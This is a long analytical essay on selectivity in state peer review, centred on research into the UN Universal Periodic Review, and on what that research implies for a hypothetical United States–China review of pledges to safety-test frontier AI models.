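# How states judge rivals and allies in peer review, and what it means for a United States–China review of AI pledges

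## How governments review one another

In peer review between states, governments examine another government's conduct against a shared standard and comment on it. Governments use peer review for economic policy, the environment, finance, security and human rights. No court or penalty enforces the findings, so their influence depends on whether a government cares what other governments say, which is doubtful between rivals. If the United States and China reviewed how well each had kept its pledges about artificial intelligence (AI), either might take the other's criticism seriously or dismiss it as hostility.

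The best evidence comes from human rights. Since 2008, members of the United Nations have examined one another's human rights records under the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), in which states review both allies and rivals. The UN publishes the recommendations and the answers.

In theory, peer review is friendly. *Peer Review*, Pagani's paper on the practice of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, describes the goal as helping the reviewed state improve its policy, adopt best practices and comply with established standards. Iannantuoni, Dietrich and Reinsberg call such reviews "soft governance" because they try to induce compliance rather than coerce it. That goal is plausible among OECD members, who mostly get on, but the UPR also includes rivals such as India and Pakistan.

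### Why the United Nations started over in 2006

The UPR followed the failure of the Commission on Human Rights, which was the UN's main human rights body until 2006 and met in Geneva for six weeks a year. In his *Secretary-General's Address to the Commission on Human Rights* of April 2005, Kofi Annan told the members that they should replace the Commission, because "the politicization of its sessions and the selectivity of its work" had undermined it. His report on UN reform, *In Larger Freedom*, attributed this to states seeking seats "to protect themselves against criticism or to criticize others". Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, wrote that week that the world's most abusive governments came to Geneva each year to spare each other criticism.

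The Commission could act on the situation in particular countries, and its members decided which ones, so a government with something to hide had good reason to want a seat. Annan proposed a new council that would serve as "a chamber of peer review" and look at how all states met all their obligations. The UN General Assembly created the Human Rights Council in March 2006 and gave it the task of periodic review.

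The UN Human Rights Council set out the procedure in June 2007 in *Institution-building of the United Nations Human Rights Council* (2007). Parts of it answer Annan's charge. Every UN member comes up for review, in an order that was started by drawing lots and then runs alphabetically, so nobody chooses whom to examine. The Council's own members had to undergo review during their term, so a seat no longer protected them from scrutiny. The resolution also asks reviewers to proceed in a "non-selective" and "non-politicized" manner, but nothing in it enforces this, so governments remain free to choose what to say.

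### One cycle, from report to report

Singapore completed a full round in less than eight months in 2026. It submitted its report in February and went before the other governments in May, and the Council adopted the outcome on 28 September, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore supports 71% of human rights recommendations by UN member states*.

Each review begins with three documents. The government under review writes a national report of up to 20 pages. The UN's human rights office compiles the findings of UN bodies in up to 10 pages and summarises submissions from civil groups and other outsiders in up to 10 more. The government's own account can therefore be as long as the other two documents combined. A single group may submit no more than 2,815 words, according to *New UPR Modalities for the Second Cycle* (2014) by UPR Info, a Geneva organisation that helps people take part in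 the reviews. About a month before the session, civil groups also brief diplomats in person at meetings that UPR Info organises.

The next step is an interactive dialogue, which lasts three and a half hours. The UN Human Rights Council's *Follow-up to the Human Rights Council resolution 16/21* (2011) allots the state under review up to 70 minutes to present its report, reply and conclude. All the other governments share the remaining 140 minutes. Any UN member may speak, whether or not it sits on the 47-member Council. Council members get three minutes each and other states get two. If too many sign up, everyone gets two minutes, and if there is still not enough time, the speakers divide it equally. They speak in alphabetical order, starting from a country drawn by lot, and the chair cuts the microphone of anyone who runs over. Civil groups may attend, but only governments may speak.

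Gianni Magazzeni, who headed the UN's work on the UPR until 2023, writes in his foreword to Lane's *The Universal Periodic Review and the UK* (2026) that each state under review receives an average of about 280 recommendations from some 105 governments. If 105 governments share 140 minutes, each has 80 seconds, enough for two or three points. A delegation cannot cover a country's whole record in that time, so it has to choose, and it can go easy on a friend by choosing an easy subject.

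The people doing the picking are diplomats, who speak for their governments and under instruction from them. FIACAT, a Christian federation against torture, describes the UPR as an intergovernmental mechanism "subject to political and diplomatic considerations", unlike the UN's treaty bodies, the committees of independent experts that monitor each human rights treaty. Three Council members, also drawn by lot, help to prepare the report of the session, but they do not act as judges. (The state under review may ask for one of them to come from its own region, and may once ask for a replacement.)

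Expert opinion still influences these reviews indirectly. Carraro, in *When Recommendations Collide*, drew on 22 interviews with diplomats, committee experts, UN staff and campaigners, and found that governments commonly consult the expert committees' reports when they draft recommendations. They sometimes soften the committees' wording, and the state under review can then carry out the milder version and treat the matter as settled.

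A recommendation is a request or comment that a reviewing state puts on record and that the state under review must answer. Some recommendations, and many of the remarks around them, amount to shaming, which is public criticism of a government for breaking a norm. Others offer advice or congratulations. Criticism and praise are both normal in the same session. At Tajikistan's review on 5 November 2026, governments praised the country for ratifying the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, while Germany spoke of repression "including through torture and lack of judicial independence", according to Human Rights Watch's *Tajikistan* (2026).

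The state under review can either support a recommendation, which means accepting it, or note it, which means recording it without accepting it. It cannot formally reject one, though Carraro glosses "noted" as "not support". Governments usually take three or four months to decide, after consulting at home. Singapore supported 243 of its 342 recommendations, or 71 per cent. The other 99 included 22 on the death penalty and 12 on freedom of speech, expression and assembly. An acceptance rate measures a government's willingness to agree to recommendations, and it can rise without any change by the government if reviewers ask for less.

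The outcome report contains a summary of the proceedings, the recommendations and the state's responses, and any further commitments the state volunteers. The full Council then adopts it in a sitting of up to an hour, where civil groups get their first chance to speak. UPR Info's *Strengthening the Universal Periodic Review* (2026) says that governments mostly use this hour to repeat themselves, so that the adoption "risks becoming a procedural formality". The state receives no grade, and the recommendations are not legally binding, even those it has supported.

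The next review, about four and a half years later, is supposed to concentrate on what the state did about the recommendations it accepted. A progress report at the halfway point is voluntary. Tajikistan accepted 172 of 234 recommendations in 2021. According to Human Rights Watch, its government then failed to carry out key ones and closed more than 500 nongovernmental organisations in 2022 alone. Human Rights Watch campaigns against such governments, and one bad case does not show how well the UPR works on average. But the case does show the limit of the procedure, since Tajikistan faced only another round of recommendations in 2026. For a state that stays away altogether, the rules provide only that the Council will "address, as appropriate" persistent non-cooperation. That provision was tested when the United States missed its own review for the second time on 10 November 2026, as Human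 Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) reports.

### What counts as selectivity

Annan used "selectivity" and "politicization" side by side, and many writers treat them as the same thing. Measuring selectivity requires a narrower definition. Here it means the effect of the reviewer's political relationship with the reviewed state on what the reviewer says. A reviewer is selective if its criticism of the same conduct changes depending on whether the reviewed state is a friend or a rival.

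Nobody can run that experiment on real governments, but the UPR comes fairly close. When a hundred governments comment on Tajikistan in one session, they are all looking at the same conduct. They differ in more than their closeness to Tajikistan, though. Germany may raise jailed journalists with everybody, in which case its sharp words to a distant government show concern for journalists rather than selectivity. So a researcher also has to look at what Germany says to partners whose records are about as bad. The UPR has produced tens of thousands of recommendations, enough to make such comparisons statistically. *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021) finds that governments go easier on their friends, though how much easier varies markedly from one human rights issue to another.

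Selectivity is different from weakness, though people often confuse the two. If a reviewer tells every government that has jailed journalists to "continue its efforts" on press freedom, the recommendation is weak and may be useless, but it is not selective, because friends and rivals get the same one. A reviewer can also be selective without being weak, by being tough on its friends and even tougher on its rivals.

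Selectivity is also different from error. If a rival says that a government is holding 40 journalists, and it is, the statement is true even if the rival makes it out of spite and would never make it about an ally. The silence of the government's friends reflects the bias as much as the rival's criticism does. A government that answers "you only say this because you dislike us" may be right about the motive, but it has not denied the fact. Scholars of peer review disagree about the separate question of whether others should give the charge less weight.

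### When the standard is a state's own promise

A review of AI pledges would use a different standard from the UPR. Pledge review is the periodic examination of commitments that each state has set for itself. UPR reviewers mostly apply standards that states hold in common: the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the treaties that the reviewed state has joined. The UPR already includes some pledge review, however, because the 2007 resolution also covers a state's voluntary pledges, including those it made when it stood for election to the Council. A supported recommendation also works much like a pledge at the next review.

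A government might, for example, pledge that no company in its country will release a frontier AI model (one among the most capable of its day) until a government laboratory has tested whether the model helps people make biological weapons. Under pledge review, another government may ask whether the laboratory tested each model before its release. It has no standing to ask why the laboratory ignored cyberattacks or why the pledge leaves out military systems, because the pledge covers neither. Under a shared standard, it could ask those questions too.

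A government reviewed against its own pledges cannot call the standard foreign, but it can set an easy one. If it expects hostile reviewers, it has a reason to keep its pledges modest and vague.

Pledge review also makes selectivity harder to spot. Suppose two governments each let a company release a model a month before any testing, but only one had made the pledge above. Only that government broke its word, so a reviewer who criticises it alone may be even-handed. A fair test of selectivity has to compare governments that made the same promise and behaved the same way. In the UPR, outsiders can at least compare what a state's rivals and friends say about the same facts. If the United States and China reviewed only each other, each would have a single reviewer, and outsiders would have no friend's review to compare with it.

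## What states say to friends and to rivals

Researchers have used the UPR to make that comparison for almost every country in the world, and hardly anyone disputes their finding that governments go easier on their friends. Scholars start from it whether they think politics has ruined the procedure or makes it work. The diplomats who do the reviewing see it too. They commonly described the UPR as highly politicised when Carraro surveyed and interviewed them for a 2017 article, according to *State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review* (Cox 2019).

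Officials occasionally admit in public that alliances affect how they judge other states. In 2015 a reporter asked the US State Department about the nomination of Saudi Arabia to chair a UN human rights panel while the kingdom was planning to behead a young dissident. "We would welcome it," the official replied. "We're close allies." Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten open *The Relational Politics of Shame* (2018) with that exchange, then measure how much such loyalties affect what governments say in the Universal Periodic Review (UPR). Later researchers have built on their data, including Jang and Woo, whose *Who gets picked on and why?* (2025) extends it to the third UPR cycle.

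### Scoring 41,066 recommendations

Terman and Voeten used 41,066 recommendations, all those that governments put on record in the first twenty sessions, from 2008 to 2014. The recommendations covered 192 countries in the first cycle and 112 in the second. UPR Info had copied them from the official reports and sorted them by hand into five classes, mainly by verb. McMahon (2012), in *The Universal Periodic Review*, gives examples of each. In the lowest class, Ghana advised Botswana to seek contributions from the international community. In the second, Egypt encouraged Bangladesh to "continue its efforts" to develop its human rights institution. In the third, Switzerland asked Cuba to "consider" measures towards ending the death penalty. In the fourth, the Netherlands told Barbados to make its police more professional. In the fifth, which includes specific demands, Chile told Burkina Faso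 to abolish the death penalty.

Terman and Voeten reduced the five classes to a three-step severity score. A recommendation scores 1 if it praises the state under review or asks for almost nothing, 2 if it encourages some general action, and 3 if it asks the government to change its behaviour. The scale does seem to measure severity, since the governments under review accepted 96 per cent of the recommendations that scored 1, 84 per cent of those that scored 2, and 56 per cent of those that scored 3.

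The measure of friendship is based on votes in the UN General Assembly. Political scientists use these votes to place governments on a single scale, where those that usually vote together sit close together. Geopolitical affinity is the negative of the distance between two governments on that scale, so a higher number means a closer pair. Terman and Voeten also recorded whether the two governments had a formal military alliance, whether either sold arms to the other, and how much of a donor's aid went to the other.

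Comparing raw averages would mislead, because some governments are blunt with everyone. In the first cycle, McMahon found, African and Asian governments leaned towards soft recommendations and Western ones towards specific demands, while the more democratic governments in every region asked for more. Terman and Voeten therefore used fixed effects, which are separate adjustments for each reviewer, each reviewed state and each year. Leaving out the smaller terms, their model has this form:

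severity = reviewer's habit + reviewed state's usual treatment + year − 0.13 × affinity

Suppose Germany's recommendations average 2.5 in severity, and Tajikistan usually receives recommendations 0.1 above the norm. If the relationship between the two makes no difference, Germany's recommendations to Tajikistan should average about 2.6. If Germany and other reviewers are milder than expected toward governments they vote with, and harsher than expected toward governments they vote against, the affinity term measures that pattern. The model also accounts for whether the two states share a region, whether the reviewer faces its own review that year, and how much better or worse the reviewer's record is than the other state's on torture, killings and similar abuses.

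Silence is a further difficulty, because reviewers made recommendations in only a quarter of the 58,224 possible pairings of a reviewer with a state under review. Those who spoke were not a random sample. McMahon reports that some states under review in the first cycle asked friendly governments to speak, often promising to do the same for them later. The speakers' list was first come, first served at the time, and diplomats told of queuing before dawn to get on it.

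To correct for this, Terman and Voeten used a Heckman selection model, which first estimates how likely each government was to speak and then estimates the severity of what it said, adjusting for the fact that only some governments spoke. The method needs a variable that makes a government more likely to speak without affecting its tone. They chose membership of the Human Rights Council, since members speak more often and, they argue, have no reason to be harsher or milder than other governments. That assumption is open to doubt. If some governments still seek seats for the reasons Annan gave, members would tend to take a particular tone. But Terman and Voeten do not rely on Council membership alone, since their fixed effects already remove most of what is constant about each reviewer.

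### How much easier

The severity score falls by 0.13 when affinity rises by one standard deviation, a typical difference between pairs of governments. The table shows this result alongside those for other ties.

| The reviewer's tie to the state under review | Severity of its recommendations (scale of 1 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Votes one standard deviation closer in the General Assembly | 0.13 lower |
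| Is a formal military ally | 0.04 lower |
| Buys arms from it | 0.09 lower, more clearly so when the model omits affinity |
| Sells arms to it | No detectable difference |
| Gives it a large share of its aid | Up to 0.64 lower |
| Receives aid from it | Lower, but not reliably |

A fall of 0.13 is equivalent to thirteen in every hundred recommendations moving down one step, for example from a demand for change to a general encouragement. A delegation that makes two recommendations per review would soften one of them by one step in about one review out of four. Nobody listening to a single session could notice that, and detecting it takes tens of thousands of recommendations. If the effect is linear, as the model assumes, a reviewer is about 0.4 steps more severe toward a government three standard deviations away in its votes than toward one with identical votes.

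Terman and Voeten measured aid as a share of everything the donor gives, so the figure of 0.64 for aid donors, which is much larger than the others, seems to describe the difference between a donor that gives a country none of its aid and one that gives it all. A donor that sends a country a tenth of its aid would then soften by about 0.06. Few donors concentrate their aid much more than that, though Terman and Voeten note that the United States gives large proportions to Israel and Egypt. Recipients seem to be careful in return. Terman and Voeten quote an African diplomat who "would think twice" before criticising Western donors such as the United States and Britain, although the statistical evidence for recipients as a group is shaky.

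Terman and Voeten expected both arms sellers and arms buyers to soften their words, since both value the trade, but found that only buyers did. They also thought that governments facing their own review in the same year might hold back for fear of reprisals, but these governments spoke more often than others and were no more lenient.

Alliances and arms sales do not always stop governments from criticising one another severely. Military allies made 1,454 recommendations at the highest grade of severity, about 3.5 per cent of all recommendations in the data, and governments that sold arms to the state under review made 339. Without the total number of recommendations that allies made to each other, we cannot tell how often allies are this harsh.

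Affinity also makes a government more likely to speak, which leaves critics less time. The severity score does not measure this effect. Reviewers now share a fixed 140 minutes, so 105 governments would have 80 seconds each, and twenty more friendly speakers would cut that to 67. Friendly governments can therefore help without saying anything false.

In Tunisia's 2008 review, more than 50 of the 64 governments that spoke used their time to congratulate it on its human rights. Japan, an aid donor, called it a model of democracy. France, the former colonial power and also a donor, avoided torture and freedom of expression. Nearly half of the speakers belonged to the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, whose members tend to act together at the UN. The legal scholar Allehone Abebe, whom Cox quotes, made a similar count and found that non-Western governments were rather critical of Britain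 but made no comparable criticism of developing countries. Tunisia is an extreme case because it was reviewed in the UPR's first session, when governments could still manipulate the list of speakers and states received 47 recommendations on average. Reforms that took effect in 2012 guaranteed every government a turn to speak, which made it harder to keep critics out.

### Changing the subject

The severity score measures how much a reviewer asks for, but not what the request is about. In the fourth session South Africa, which was not a rival of Russia, asked it to adopt laws against domestic violence "if it has not done so already". The verb put this request in the highest class, as a specific demand, but it posed no danger to the Russian government. Switzerland asked Cuba to "consider" steps towards abolition, which was a gentler request about a more serious power of the state.

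Terman and Joshua Byun used the same data to study which issues states raise. *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* examines 57,867 recommendations on 54 issues. An issue is sensitive if criticism on it threatens a government's legitimacy or its hold on power, and safe otherwise. They found that friends more often raise education and women's rights, while rivals more often raise free expression and torture.

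Terman and Byun argue that a reviewer has reason to avoid criticising a friend, because criticism annoys the government that receives it. Reviewers criticise their friends anyway because other governments are watching, and a reviewer earns credit with them by being seen to enforce human rights norms. A reviewer that only congratulates its friends earns none. By telling a friend to get more girls into school, it can earn the credit with little harm to the friendship. With a rival, the reviewer has no friendship to protect and may want to weaken the other government. Accusing a rival of torture or of jailing journalists earns the same credit and does more damage.

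On this account, friends may criticise each other often, and even sharply, as long as they keep to subjects that do not endanger the government in power. A simple theory of leniency would not predict this. A count of critical recommendations could therefore look balanced even though friends and rivals raise different subjects. This is bad for prisoners, because the government holding them hears about torture disproportionately from countries it regards as hostile, while the countries it trusts raise subjects such as schools.

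Terman and Voeten's earlier results partly fit this division. Governments under review were ten percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation on women, children or trafficking than one on the baseline group of issues, and they resisted recommendations on torture, killings and the death penalty. That is roughly what one would expect if the first set of issues is safe and the second sensitive. But governments most resisted recommendations on migration, including citizenship and refugees. Among the most demanding recommendations, those on migration were twelve to fourteen points less likely to be accepted. Foreign complaints about asylum procedures rarely threaten anyone's hold on power, so governments evidently refuse recommendations for other reasons too, such as cost or voters' opinions. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that an issue is sensitive in Terman and Byun's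 sense.

A subject's sensitivity also varies by country. Women's rights may be a comfortable topic for most governments, but in Iran they bear directly on the government's authority. The death of Mahsa Amini in custody there in 2022 set off months of protest over compulsory veiling. Any single ranking of issues from safe to sensitive is an average, so it will be wrong for some pairs of governments.

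### North Korea as a reviewer

North Korea, which has no reputation for defending human rights, was selective about which reviews it commented on. Jang and Woo collected every recommendation it made to other states between April 2008 and January 2021. It commented on 111 of the 537 reviews of other governments that it could have, or about one in five. That rate was higher than Eritrea's (4 per cent) and close to Syria's (19 per cent), but much lower than Iran's (47 per cent) or Switzerland's (62 per cent).

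Jang and Woo counted recommendations in the top three of UPR Info's five classes, from "consider" upwards, as shaming, and those in the bottom two as "back-patting". North Korea told Australia in 2021 to end "deep-rooted racism, racial discrimination, and xenophobia". But it recommended that Myanmar continue its economic growth of 8 per cent a year, a compliment that has little to do with human rights.

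Economic sanctions made the largest difference. An average country that had not imposed its own sanctions on North Korea had a 5 per cent chance of receiving at least one shaming recommendation from it, compared with 33 per cent for a country that had. The chance of receiving back-patting was 10 per cent for countries that had not imposed sanctions, and no sanctioning country ever received any. Jang and Woo left out UN Security Council sanctions because they apply to every member. Voting in the General Assembly also mattered. The chance of shaming was 4 per cent for a state that voted exactly as North Korea did, 10 per cent at a distance of two points, 17 per cent at three, and about 40 per cent at the far end of the scale.

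Neither the reviewed country's actual human rights record nor trade nor aid had a significant effect on whether North Korea shamed it. This is as close to pure selectivity as the UPR literature gets, although Cuba and Vietnam, both friends, were among the ten countries that North Korea shamed most. Countries that were more authoritarian received more of both kinds of recommendation. The subjects North Korea raised differed more clearly between friends and rivals. It raised detention and freedom of expression with the United States, South Korea and Germany, and matters such as education, corruption and minority rights with Venezuela, Vietnam and Syria. Terman and Byun found a similar split among reviewers in general.

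North Korea has also become more aggressive over time, with the average country's chance of receiving a shaming recommendation from it rising from 3 per cent in the first cycle to 28 per cent in the third. Part of the reason may be the UN commission of inquiry that in 2014 accused North Korea of crimes against humanity. North Korean diplomats took a larger part in UN human rights debates afterwards, and when Jang and Woo account for the inquiry, the link with General Assembly votes becomes less certain. The sanctions result is also hard to interpret because almost all the sanctioning states are in the European Union or are close partners of the United States. North Korea may have been retaliating for the sanctions themselves or attacking the Western camp that imposed them.

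### Bad records still attract criticism

Cox tested whether a government's conduct, and not only its friendships, affects how much criticism it receives. He compared the number of recommendations each state received with its score on an index of civil and political freedoms, including speech, assembly, religion, movement and elections, which runs from 0 (no respect) to 14 (full respect). The data covered the first cycle, apart from Nicaragua, and 126 reviews from the second. So that compliments would not inflate the totals, Cox counted only civil and political rights recommendations in the top two of UPR Info's five classes, the action-oriented ones.

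For each point of improvement on the index, a state received almost four fewer of these recommendations. Over the whole index, the difference would be more than fifty, when most states received a little over two hundred recommendations of all kinds. Some of the gap arises because Cox counted a recommendation twice if it dealt with two issues. The relationship held in every version of the model, whichever region Cox controlled for. States with worse records on women's rights also received more recommendations on that subject.

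Cox's finding is consistent with Terman and Voeten's because Cox added up what all the reviewers said to a state, while Terman and Voeten studied which reviewers said it. A government that tortures prisoners will hear more about torture than one that does not, even if all the comments come from governments it is on poor terms with. Terman and Voeten also found that individual reviewers responded somewhat to conduct. Governments commented more often and more severely when their own record on abuses such as torture was better than that of the state under review.

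States with worse records received more criticism, but Cox found no clear relationship between a state's record and the share of the recommendations it received that called for action. One possible reason is that a state's friends also speak up when it is in trouble, adding soft recommendations alongside the hard ones, though Cox's totals don't show which states made which recommendations.

Cox also found some evidence of regional protection. African and Latin American states received fewer strong recommendations on civil and political rights than other states with comparable records, and European states received more. On women's rights, no region differed significantly from the rest, which fits Terman and Byun's idea that governments will raise safe subjects with anyone. Countries with larger economies also attracted more comment because of their size. The United States received 507 recommendations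 in 2010, while the other 46 states under review averaged about 222, a difference that its record alone does not plausibly explain.

The link between conduct and criticism is older than the UPR. A 2006 study by James Lebovic and Erik Voeten, as summarised by Jang and Woo, found that both a country's actual conduct and its political ties influenced whom the old Commission on Human Rights criticised, and that political ties had counted for less since the end of the Cold War. Annan's description of the Commission as captured by politics was therefore fair but incomplete.

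### Where the measurements are weak

General Assembly votes are an imperfect measure of friendship because many of them concern human rights, including resolutions that condemn particular countries. Two governments may vote alike because they hold the same view of what governments owe their citizens, and that view would also make them less critical of each other's conduct. Some of the 0.13 could therefore reflect agreement about rights rather than loyalty to a friend. A formal alliance is a better indicator of a bond separate from opinions about human rights, and it made a difference of only 0.04. That comparison is not decisive, because allies tend to vote together, and in a model that includes both measures the alliance's effect may be attributed to the votes.

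The voting scale also gives some odd results. In 2019 it placed Costa Rica, a stable democracy, almost exactly where it placed North Korea. In 2021 it put Syria nearly as far from North Korea as Britain was, although Syria is one of the countries North Korea praised most. Jang and Woo attribute the Syrian anomaly to Syria's unusual votes on several issues. They also report a correlation of −0.18 between voting distance and sanctions, which they take to mean that distant countries sanction North Korea more. A negative correlation would mean they sanction it less, so either the sign is a mistake or the scale is a poor guide to hostility towards North Korea. Sanctions are a clearer sign of a bad relationship than any pattern of votes.

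Scoring severity by the verb has its own problems. "Ratify" belongs in the most demanding class, but for many governments ratifying another treaty is a small matter. Jang and Woo count "strengthen" and "promote" as shaming, even when a friend is asking for more of something the government already boasts about, which may help to explain why Cuba and Vietnam appear on the list of shamed states. The verb can also hide the target. North Korea recommended that Iran "continue efforts" to protect vulnerable groups affected by economic sanctions and "unilateral coercive measures". This is scored as approval of Iran, although its purpose was probably to accuse the United States and others. The data also exclude compliments made outside the recommendations. Most of the praise for Tunisia in 2008 was of that sort, so the scores may understate how kind friends are to each other.

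These results are correlations, because friendships between states are not randomly assigned. Fixed effects control for each government's steady habits, but not for traits peculiar to a pair, such as a shared language, a colonial past or similar legal systems. A better test would follow the same two governments as their relationship improved or collapsed while the reviewed government's conduct stayed the same. Terman and Voeten could not do this because each pair met only once or twice in their data. Further cycles would make such a test possible by adding more meetings for every pair.

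The number of recommendations almost tripled between the first and third cycles, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review* (2025). Terman and Voeten's figures come from the years when governments were still learning how to use the procedure, and if North Korea is any guide, some have since learned to use it more aggressively. Jang and Woo's data cover most of the third cycle but describe a single, very unusual reviewer. The data end in January 2021, before the fourth cycle opened in November 2022 and before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine hardened the divisions among the governments doing the reviewing.

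## The view that selectivity makes peer review worthless

Some critics conclude that reviews this partial are not worth holding. Brett Schaefer of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, made much of that case in *Universal Periodic Review Reflects “Deficiencies” of Human Rights Council* (2021), written as the United States was finishing its third review. He wrote that "the goal for most of the participants is to advance political agendas". Nearly a third of the recommendations to the United States, he said, either accused it of international crimes or urged it to do things it had decided against, such as joining treaties and ending the death penalty. The accusers included China, Cuba, Iran and Syria.

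Schaefer also complained that the United States received 347 recommendations in that cycle, compared with 346 for China, 329 for Iran and 258 for Saudi Arabia. In his view, this lets the worst governments claim moral equivalence with the United States. These totals are weak evidence because they include compliments and mild requests. Governments also urge many countries to end the death penalty, so that request is a poor sign of hostility to the United States.

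Schaefer makes a stronger case about what goes into the record. North Korea claimed to support freedom of expression, and Russia claimed that its journalists could speak "without fear of reprisal". The UN published both claims, which gave them what he calls "the patina of U.N. endorsement". He also cites UN Watch, which monitors the UN and found that Iran, North Korea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo arrange for most of the comments on them to be praise. He concedes that the UPR can help a government that wants to improve but does not know where to start.

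Governments under review complain of bias too. China has done so, and the United States has stopped attending its own reviews.

Realists, who hold that states care above all about power and security, have a more general explanation. The British historian E. H. Carr set it out in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* in 1939. *E.H. Carr vs. Idealism* (Mearsheimer, 2005) quotes his claim that supposedly universal principles were really "the unconscious reflections of national policy". John Mearsheimer, himself a realist, concluded in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions, meaning the rules that states negotiate for dealing with one another, "have minimal influence on state behavior".

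In *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, Krasner (2001) uses the term "organized hypocrisy" for norms that governments endorse but do not act on. His figures on human rights treaties show how easily governments can endorse such norms. By September 1987 the Soviet Union, Bulgaria and Romania had each ratified 14 of the UN's 22 human rights instruments, while Switzerland had ratified eight and the United States six. East and West Germany had each ratified 16.

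None of these three works is about the UPR, which did not exist when they were written, and Mearsheimer's article is mainly about war and peace. Applying them to peer review extends their arguments, though in a natural way.

### The argument in four premises

Combining the critics' complaints with the realists' theory gives this argument:

1. Reviewers speak by friendship. They attack rivals and protect friends, whatever either has done.
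2. The government under review knows this, and so does its public.
3. A rival's criticism therefore tells them nothing, because the rival would have made it anyway. Friends, whose criticism might tell them something, stay silent or offer praise.
4. So the review costs an abusive government nothing, and gives it official praise to quote.

If all four are true, the review is useless as a way of improving anyone's conduct, and sometimes it does harm.

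The third premise is a claim about evidence, and some arithmetic shows how much it requires. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a government tortures prisoners. A rival then accuses it of torture. If the rival makes that accusation 90 per cent of the time whether or not it is true, the observer should still think the chance is 30 per cent:

0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.3

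Now suppose that the rival accuses 90 per cent of the governments that torture and 45 per cent of those that do not. The rival is still very unfair, but its accusation should raise the observer's estimate of the chance that the accused government tortures to 46 per cent. A biased critic's accusation is uninformative only if the critic is equally likely to accuse the guilty and the innocent.

North Korea, whose criticism had no clear link to other countries' records, comes close to that. Most reviewers seem different, since states with worse records attract more criticism (from friends and rivals taken together) and the average reviewer softens its words to friends only slightly. The arithmetic also applies only to accusations without details. If the rival names the prison and the prisoners, journalists can check the claim, and the rival's motive matters much less.

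The fourth premise has a different weakness. If everybody knows that reviewers base their judgments on friendship, everybody should discount the praise as well as the criticism, and the praise would be useless to the government that receives it. The argument can survive if audiences know different things. Foreign diplomats may discount everything, while citizens who depend on state media hear only the compliments. But then the second premise is false for those citizens, and the harm depends on what their government lets them read.

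### The argument applied to AI pledges

Suppose the United States and China have each pledged to test whether frontier models can help with biological weapons before releasing them, and each government reports once a year on how well the other has kept its pledge.

American officials would have reasons to find Chinese companies careless whatever the companies had done. A charge of recklessness might help American firms win customers abroad or help justify restrictions on Chinese ones. Chinese officials would have similar reasons to find fault with American companies. If Washington reported that a Chinese laboratory had skipped its tests, Chinese officials could reply that Washington always says such things, and other countries could not easily tell whether the report was true. Because the only reviewer would be a rival, no criticism would come as a surprise. Each government could dismiss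 the other's report while telling the world that it had submitted to review.

When relations between the United States and China improve, for instance before a summit, both governments might choose to find nothing wrong with how the other has kept its AI pledges. People expect a rival to complain, so an undeserved pass from a rival would mislead them more than undeserved praise from an ally.

Even some opponents of realism would see difficulties in a review between just two states. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, defend institutions against Mearsheimer, mainly by arguing that they give governments information they would otherwise lack. But they accept that institutions will not matter between two states that are alone in the world and whose interests conflict completely. The United States and China share at least one interest, since neither wants a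 terrorist to get help with a pathogen, but they are closer to that case than most pairs of governments that meet in the UPR.

Mearsheimer allows that states can follow their ideals when the balance of power is not at stake, and gives the American intervention in Somalia in 1992–93 as an example. A realist could therefore believe that Switzerland's criticism of a distant, minor country is sincere. But Mearsheimer argues that states choose power when it conflicts with their ideals. If Washington and Beijing regard AI as a source of military strength, a realist would expect them to choose power on AI too.

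The argument is weaker for AI than for human rights in one respect. Krasner distinguishes conventions, in which one ruler's compliance does not depend on another's, from contracts, in which it does. Human rights treaties are conventions, because Norway will not start jailing journalists because Tajikistan does. AI pledges would probably be more like contracts. If testing slows American companies down, an American government that believes China has stopped testing may stop too. China would then have a reason to care what the Americans believe, even if they are hostile. A realist would reply that the threat to abandon the pledge is what would keep each side compliant, and that governments would rely on their spies to detect cheating. So the review adds something only if it finds facts that the intelligence services would miss.

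### Condemning in a rival what one excuses in a friend

A separate argument is that selective criticism is inconsistent. A state that condemns another for jailing journalists appeals to a rule that no government may jail them. If it excuses an ally that does the same, listeners can reasonably infer that it does not believe in the rule and dislikes the accused state for some other reason.

Governments use this reply because it works on some audiences. In 2009 Sri Lanka's army was attacking Tamil civilians as well as Tamil rebels. When Western governments objected, President Mahinda Rajapaksa's government called them hypocrites and pointed to their own "war on terror". Keen (2025), reviewing Rochelle Terman's *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, writes that the government was trying both to deflect criticism and to rally supporters at home against foreign enemies, and that it had some success in rallying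 them.

A government that criticises a rival but not a friend for the same conduct can become consistent by dropping the charge against the rival or by bringing it against the friend too. The rival wants the charge dropped. But in *The Logic of Consistency and the Rise of Human Rights Institutions*, which traces a hundred years of argument about who should examine whom, Macaj (2020) argues that over the long run governments have been pushed towards scrutinising friends as well. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about human rights, but both resisted outside scrutiny of their own conduct. They still appealed to universal principles, often for selfish reasons. Macaj argues that these appeals gradually compelled states to accept permanent scrutiny of every state, whether or not they had intended it.

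The UPR fits that account, since it followed Annan's complaint about selectivity and reviews every UN member state. Carr made a similar point about propaganda. In a passage Mearsheimer quotes, he argued that governments present their propaganda in terms of international ideals because there is a common stock of such ideals to appeal to, "however limited and however weakly held". Carr also did not think anyone could be a completely consistent realist. In *The Limitations of Realism*, a chapter of his 1939 book, he wrote that consistent realism leaves no room for "a right of moral judgement", which he considered essential to political thinking.

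So the consistency argument is a weaker case against peer review than it looks. It damages the accuser, but it also commits everyone who uses it to the rule. That commitment may have limited effect, because governments may be shamed into reviewing everyone and still ignore the reviewers' findings, as Krasner's account of organized hypocrisy would lead us to expect.

In a review between the United States and China, the accused government would most naturally point to the accuser's own conduct. If Washington complained that a Chinese company had released an untested model, Beijing would look for an American company that had done the same. That reply would be logically weaker if only China had promised to test, but many listeners would still think poorly of a government that criticised others for breaking a promise it had refused to make.

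### Why anyone bothers to spare a friend

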